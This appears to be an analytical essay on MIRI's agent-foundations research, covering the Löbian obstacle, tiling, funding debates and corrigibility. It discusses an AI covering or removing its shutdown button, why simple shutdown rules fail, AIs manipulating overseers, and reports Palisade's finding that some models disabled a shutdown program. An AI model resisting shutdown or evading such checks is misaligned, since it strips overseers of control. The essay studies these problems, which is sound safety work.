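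Robotics suggests that both sides are partly right. The designer of a surgical robot has to work out early which tools it must hold and how far it must move, because later refinement can't fix a robot built to the wrong requirements. Across the field, however, the main bottleneck has moved from gearboxes to motors and processors, and more recently to vision and batteries. Engineers could still use the better gearboxes after the bottleneck moved.

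Current methods may only have to keep AIs trustworthy until those AIs can take over safety research and develop the next methods, rather than all the way to superintelligence. But an AI might produce convincing research that fails on the next design, and people who don't understand what carries over between designs won't catch the mistake. They could judge the AI by its record on questions that are easier to check, but they would also need to know that its successors, and their successors, would stay safe. This is very close to the problem Fallenstein raised about a long series of successors. The question behind the tiling research may therefore have stayed relevant longer than the model of an AI used to study it.

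Developers could also avoid the change by continuing to enlarge neural networks that they know how to study, even if another approach promised faster progress. Even one defender of this idea thought that careful use of current methods might only reduce the risk of handing over to a superintelligence to perhaps 25%. The idea might not work at all, because today's methods may stop improving or become too expensive before they produce a superintelligence. It would also require every leading developer to turn down a better design, and Christiano explained in 2016 why a few defectors could be enough to undermine such an agreement.

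## Is formal work worth doing if its model turns out wrong?

Yudkowsky didn't expect the Löbian obstacle to stop anyone from building an AI. In Open Philanthropy's transcript of the October 2013 meeting, he said the correct theory of AI might avoid the obstacle, or somebody might find a very simple way round it. He valued it as "something crisp enough that you could get started on reflectivity", meaning an AI's reasoning about its own reasoning.

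Steinhardt had heard this several times and misunderstood it each time. When Yudkowsky said it wasn't a big obstacle, Steinhardt assumed he meant it was a small one.

Steinhardt then suggested that Yudkowsky might be wrong about what mattered for friendly AI. Yudkowsky answered that the Löbian obstacle would probably turn out to be irrelevant. He found it plausible, though "kind of sad", that nobody had learned anything about reflectivity from working on it. He thought it much less likely, but still possible, that self-modification was the wrong way to approach AI.

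This defence can hold even if MIRI's model is wrong, but only if the work still has some benefit in that case. A precisely stated problem might attract researchers, and working on it might teach them how self-modification behaves or which questions about safe AI are well posed. Any one of these benefits could occur without the others.

### Recruiting researchers

Stating a problem so that outsiders can solve it takes a lot of work. Yudkowsky guessed that stating the Löbian obstacle was about half the work of solving it. Amodei thought MIRI was doing too much, and that smart people would do the rest if it explained in plain English why a problem mattered. Yudkowsky doubted this, and Steinhardt agreed that more people would join in if MIRI did most of the research first.

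In the June 2013 thread, a commenter from MIRI said that people had offered to help, found no technical problems to work on, and left to do something that felt more real. Another replied that this sounded like their own history, since they had left to finish a doctorate.

Sinick wasn't persuaded, because he thought mathematical logic was far from the work that safe AI would need, so a logic problem might attract the wrong people. He suspected that some of the interest came from the pleasure of the problems, the sense of community, and how impressive people found Yudkowsky. He also expected that people who cared about AI safety would keep caring without a problem to work on, and that outsiders would take up the subject on their own once AI was closer. Others replied that a person who has spent years in another field may find it too hard to switch, and that AI might arrive too fast for anyone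 to notice in time.

Steinhardt had a similar worry about skills. MIRI wanted the most intelligent people it could find, but he wasn't sure mathematicians had the right abilities for this research.

At least one person who worked on the logic went on to do influential work on a very different kind of AI. Christiano developed his probabilistic approach to self-trust after a MIRI workshop in November 2012, and by 2017 he was training neural networks on human preferences. But he might have done the later work without the workshop, and one case is weak evidence about recruitment in general.

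Sinick was right that outsiders would take an interest. In a public Q&A, MIRI (2016) said that interest had grown a lot over the previous two years, and that researchers at OpenAI, Google, Berkeley and Oxford were often better placed than its own staff to persuade sceptics. Nobody can say how much of this would have happened without years of advocacy by MIRI and others.

### Learning from a proof that fails

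Yudkowsky also thought that people learn more from mathematics than from verbal argument, because they can check whether a proof works. In the thread he said it was neither obvious nor certain that work on the Löb problem brought anyone closer to friendly AI, but that someone who had struggled with the problem would know more about stable self-modification than someone who had only talked about it.

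The tiling research gives an example. The Alignment Forum's entry on *unbounded analysis* describes how an agent could easily approve its successor by simulating it exactly and seeing what it does. But the agent would have to be larger than its successor to do this, so each generation would have to be weaker than the last. Finding this fault led to the Vingean principle, which rules out relying on such predictions. The requirement doesn't depend on logic, and a company that lets an AI write the code for its next model faces a version of it.

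According to the same entry, the logical version may have introduced a difficulty that probabilistic agents wouldn't have. The entry presents this as a challenge, since anyone who thinks probability solves the problem can now try to show how. Researchers tried, and found that exact self-trust fails for probabilistic agents too. This result improved understanding of the problem, but its value for safety depends on whether future AIs will need to judge their own reasoning in this way.

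### The shutdown button

Late in the October meeting, Yudkowsky offered another problem, and the discussion shows how people can work out what a question means. In his example, an AI tries to build the highest possible stack of red blocks. If people switch it off, the stack will be lower, so it has a reason to remove its shutdown button. The problem is how to design an AI that pursues a goal without having such a reason.

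Steinhardt suggested a program that checks an input every thousand steps and stops if the input is 1. Engineers can add such a check to any algorithm, and he thought it would at most halve the algorithm's speed. Yudkowsky objected that the check is part of the machine the AI runs on, and that the AI could build a new machine without it.

Steinhardt then proposed an AI that builds the highest stack it can, subject to always shutting down when the signal arrives. This AI would keep the rule when it modified itself. But Yudkowsky pointed out that it would cover the button so that the signal never arrived, and Steinhardt agreed. Yudkowsky added that an AI would eventually have to protect the button from accidents, such as a stray laser or a meteorite, while still letting the people entitled to press it do so.

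In a few minutes they had ruled out two answers that sound adequate, though nobody solved the problem. Steinhardt still didn't think it was the right problem to work on, because he believed the hard version depended on other problems that should come first, including how to describe an AI that is part of the world it reasons about. Yudkowsky took this to mean that the problem wasn't crisp enough. Steinhardt disagreed and said it could be stated crisply, but the statement would have to include crisp statements of those other problems.

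This kind of progress holds up better than a theorem when the design changes, because the objection about the hand applies to any AI that plans ahead and can reach the button. But a system that answers one question at a time and has no aim beyond the answer may have no reason to interfere, which is why Steinhardt kept warning that talk of a rational agent assumed too much.

### Starting with an unlimited computer

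MIRI's 2015 essay *MIRI's Approach* describes its general method for finding such problems. MIRI asked what people would still be unable to do if the task were much simpler, for example if they had unlimited computing power. It then kept the problems that mathematicians could already work on, that other AI researchers probably wouldn't solve, and that people couldn't safely hand to a machine. MIRI claimed that solutions would be useful whatever architecture the eventual AI had, which directly answers the relevance objection.

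The method separates not knowing what an ideal solution would be from not knowing how to approximate it on a real computer. Suppose an indestructible box shows a program a conversation, asks questions about it and scores the answers. Programmers know how to get a high score with unlimited computing power, by using a version of AIXI. In 2015 nobody could do this well on a real computer, but people knew what they were trying to approximate.

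Suppose the goal is to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible, using a computer the size of Jupiter. The program can't just maximise a score, because it might tamper with whatever produces the score. It has to count the correctly bonded carbon atoms in its own model of the world, and keep counting the same thing after it learns that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. MIRI said nobody could write this program for any computer, however large.

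Its historical example was chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote about the Mechanical Turk, a machine that supposedly played chess. He correctly concluded that a person was hiding inside, but he also argued that no machine could ever play. He reasoned that each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, but "No one move in chess necessarily follows upon any one other" (quoted in Arbital's *Mechanical Turk (example)*).

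In 1950, Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfect chess by examining every possible continuation of the game. The search is finite because a long enough run of moves without a capture or a pawn move ends in a draw. No computer could finish it, but Shannon also suggested practical shortcuts, such as looking a few moves ahead and counting the pieces. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, after further discoveries about how to search efficiently. MIRI argues that somebody with the understanding of Edgar Allan Poe, who thought no machine could play chess, couldn't have started on a practical program, and that people who want to build a safe AI are in a similar position.

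The comparison is weaker than it looks. The rules of chess define exactly which positions are won, so Shannon could specify what his program should aim for. Even with unlimited computing power, we would still have to work out what a good outcome for humanity is. *unbounded analysis* warns about this problem using an imaginary philosopher who introduces a symbol for the "ideal goodness" of a chess move but can't say how to calculate it. If a paper of this kind is very easy to write, the author has probably assumed that the hard part is already solved.

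Assuming unlimited computing power can also create problems that real machines don't have. A commenter on MIRI's essay argued that the diamond problem assumes an AI with one true model of the world, which it replaces when it finds a better one. A real AI couldn't compute everything from the smallest particles up. It would keep several models and switch between them, so it would need to keep its idea of a carbon atom consistent across them. The commenter expected AI developers to solve this anyway, because any general AI would need it.

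That prediction was about half right. Language models can discuss diamond as a gemstone, a crystal or a collection of protons and electrons, and their developers built them without solving MIRI's problem in principle. But how to make an AI pursue diamond itself, rather than something that looks like diamond to its trainers, is still an open question. The success of language models doesn't refute MIRI's method, because MIRI had already listed answering questions about a conversation among the problems that people knew how to solve in principle.

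Another weakness is that people in 1836 played chess well without knowing about search trees. A programmer who writes every rule by hand needs to understand the task, but one who trains a neural network on examples may not. Sinick made a similar point in the June thread. A commenter had said that people must understand reasoning before they build something that reasons, or they won't know what they are getting, and Sinick replied that you can build a window shade and know it will block light without knowing how.

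The window shade example works well if the only question is whether an AI can be built. It works less well for safety, because you can test a shade by looking at it. MIRI's essay describes a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell, in which a search program had to design a circuit that produced a regular signal. The program found a circuit that acted as a radio and amplified the signal from a nearby computer. A simulation of the circuit board that left out radio waves would never have revealed this possibility. So we have the most reason to understand an AI in principle when testing is least reliable.

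Another commenter doubted that such understanding was available. He compared AI to computer graphics, where the best programs combine many approximations too complicated to analyse, and experts judge the programs by trying them. The essay's author replied that people could once have said the same about expert systems, programs that reason from hand-written rules, until Judea Pearl and others gave them a better foundation in probability. The commenter answered that Pearl's methods had taken over only a few areas, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks later displaced expert systems almost everywhere else. The commenter seems to have had the stronger argument on this example, although probability theory also helps people understand neural networks.

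MIRI also named Turing, Church and Kolmogorov, who worked out the foundations of computing and probability before engineers needed them. These precedents are impressive, but a list of successes doesn't show how often such attempts fail. Poe, for example, thought his conclusion about the Turk could be proved mathematically, without building anything, but his claim about machines was wrong.

### The case for waiting

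Karnofsky accepted that people would have to solve the philosophical problems of AI, but he thought they should do it later, with more capable AI as a tool. He put the chance of success without that tool at basically zero, and thought the tool might make the problem easier "by orders of magnitude" while still leaving it almost impossibly hard.

Yudkowsky didn't object to keeping people involved, but he wanted to know exactly what the plan was. An AI that helps people specify its values might manipulate them, and they may not notice if they don't know what a correct answer looks like. He compared this to building a practical theorem-prover without understanding how an ideal one would work.

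MIRI's essay gives a related answer. One reason for keeping a problem on its list was that people couldn't safely delegate it, because it is hard to trust an unreliable reasoner to design a reliable one. This counters Karnofsky's argument only if the helper is unreliable in a way that affects the results. A person can still check a proof from an untrustworthy source if another program can verify every step.

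A research fellow at MIRI extended the idea in an online discussion. He argued that if 10–50 people could solve AI safety in under 50 years, then 100–500 AIs running 1,200 times faster should be able to do it in less than a month. The speed alone would cut 50 years to about 15 days. The AIs wouldn't need to be much cleverer than people, who could control them by giving them small tasks, such as finding a proof that a computer can check or predicting which of ten papers a researcher would find useful.

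His critic, Wei Dai, doubted that the AIs would be equally good at everything. If they were better at technical problems than at philosophy, they would speed up the development of dangerous AI more than safety work. And if they had to finish fifty years of work in a month, people would have little time to check it. The fellow accepted that the plan was risky and relied on competitors staying far enough behind to leave time for it.

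In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2014) gives a reason to delay work on such risks, which he calls nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what it will look like, so later work is usually better aimed. This argument is close to Sinick's objection, but it makes no claim about the number of possible designs.

Ord also identifies work that is more useful when done early: setting a course before it becomes hard to change, improving one's own abilities, and helping the field grow. Work with many sequential steps also has to start early, whatever its subject.

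Suppose, for illustration, that a year of research had a 10% chance of being well aimed in 2014 and a 50% chance in 2024. Waiting until 2024 would make the research five times as valuable. Someone who instead spent 2014 persuading two others to each do a year of research in 2024 would produce an expected 1 well-aimed year, compared with 0.1 from doing a year of research in 2014.

Ord therefore recommended more work on direction, skills and growth in the following decade. This supports the indirect case for working on the Löbian obstacle better than the direct one. Recruiting people is a form of growth, learning how self-modification behaves is a form of self-improvement, and finding well-posed questions helps to set a course. Nearsightedness counts against proving a theorem about one particular agent, unless later steps depend on it. Ord's recommendation also helps Sinick's case, because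 there may be better ways to recruit and train people than work on a problem in mathematical logic.

As of 2026, researchers have the laboratory that Karnofsky wanted. They have used experiments to answer questions about over-optimisation that they couldn't answer with theory, so on this point the case for waiting has held up well.

The evidence is less clear about AI as a research tool. Current language models can write proofs, and a program can check a proof written in a formal language, but the check doesn't show whether a definition captures what people want. In the shutdown problem, a machine could have correctly proved that Steinhardt's second agent always obeys the signal, but somebody still had to notice that a hand over the button could keep the signal from being sent.

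Karnofsky's plan and the crispness argument may be more compatible than either side supposed. People can hand a precisely stated problem to an AI and check the answer, but they would have to take its word on a vague one. Years spent turning vague worries into precise problems might therefore be more useful once AIs can do research, though only if the problems are the right ones.

### What outsiders thought

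Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's research in 2016 and gave MIRI $500,000 despite strong reservations about the work. MIRI gave a fairly candid account of the reactions that October. Open Philanthropy's advisers didn't think that research on logical uncertainty, decision theory or trust in successors was likely to matter for safety. Reviewers had also been unimpressed by the early results that led to logical induction, though one called a different MIRI result an important milestone. Aaronson thought logical induction was important and theoretically interesting. No leading decision theorist had publicly endorsed MIRI's work on decision theory.

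These comments are about different things. A mathematician can judge whether a theorem is new and difficult without knowing whether it will help make an AI safe. Aaronson's praise is therefore good evidence about the quality of the research but weak evidence about its relevance. The results that the reviewers found unimpressive led to MIRI's most admired paper within about a year, so early judgements of this kind of research don't seem very reliable.

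Nate Soares, by then MIRI's executive director, thought that he and Christiano worked on different things largely because they disagreed about how hard it would be to align an AI without a deeper theory of its reasoning. But he added that some of Open Philanthropy's other advisers rejected MIRI's research for other reasons.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, partly because an outside machine learning expert had written a very favourable review of logical induction. In an assessment published the same year, Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, gave MIRI's research on agent design roughly a 25% chance of being applicable. He was about 75% confident that other approaches were more promising, especially training AIs to reason as people do. He noted that few AI researchers supported MIRI's approach.

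Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that the research was meant to help people deal with many different faults, not to fix one in particular. He argued that understanding better, say, how an agent should reason about actions it doesn't take would help people understand the first advanced AIs in general. This claim is hard to test because he named no specific result that anyone could check.

Dewey, a sceptic who knew the research well, put the chance at about one in four, compared with Sinick's one in ten billion, and still preferred to fund something else. The comparison isn't exact, because Dewey was judging a whole programme and Sinick a single model. But it suggests that the practical dispute was more about whether there were better uses for the money, as Sinick had also argued, than about whether the chance was tiny.

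### What became of the programme

In 2018 MIRI announced that it had begun new lines of research and would keep most of the results private by default. In late 2020 it reported that Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in this research. The new research was separate from the tiling problems of 2013, which other members of MIRI had kept studying, so its failure doesn't show that the earlier mathematics was irrelevant.

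By January 2024, MIRI had concluded that technical research was very unlikely to make AI safe in time. It prioritized public communication and government policy, and later that year it stopped supporting its agent foundations team. Its stated reason was a lack of time, which is compatible with the theory being correct. The outcome is still awkward for this research, because its main attraction was that people could start early.

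The research itself continued. Demski, whom MIRI was hiring in 2016, and his co-authors published their work on tiling and trust in 2025, and Payor's small result appeared the same year.

The shutdown problem has had the widest influence. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong called an AI corrigible if it doesn't resist correction by its makers. They examined making an AI indifferent to whether its shutdown button is pressed. If the block-stacking AI expects a stack of 100 blocks when left alone and 20 when switched off, its designers could give it a bonus worth 80 blocks for being switched off. It would then have no reason to cover the button. But it would also have no reason to keep the button working, so it might leave the button out of a successor if that saved a little effort. They found no design that met all their requirements.

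Other researchers took up the question quickly. In 2016, MIRI cited interest from Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley and a collaboration between Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and DeepMind. An early result of that interest was Orseau and Armstrong's theorem about Q-learning and Sarsa, which used a different definition and proof.

People now ask the same question about language models. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave several models a series of problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. Some of the models disabled the shutdown program and carried on. This looks much like what the AI with the red blocks did, although the experiment can't show whether the models wanted to finish or had simply learned in training to remove obstacles to a task.

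Palisade used the concept of an AI that accepts shutdown, but it didn't need a theorem about indifference. Developers who train models to accept correction don't rely on one either. They use examples and feedback, then test whether the model behaves as they hoped. But the mathematics helped show in advance why a sensible-sounding rule might fail, which is useful to someone designing a test.

The Löbian obstacle has had less influence of either kind. None of the leading AIs uses proofs to decide whether to accept a successor, so engineers have had no reason to use the theorem.
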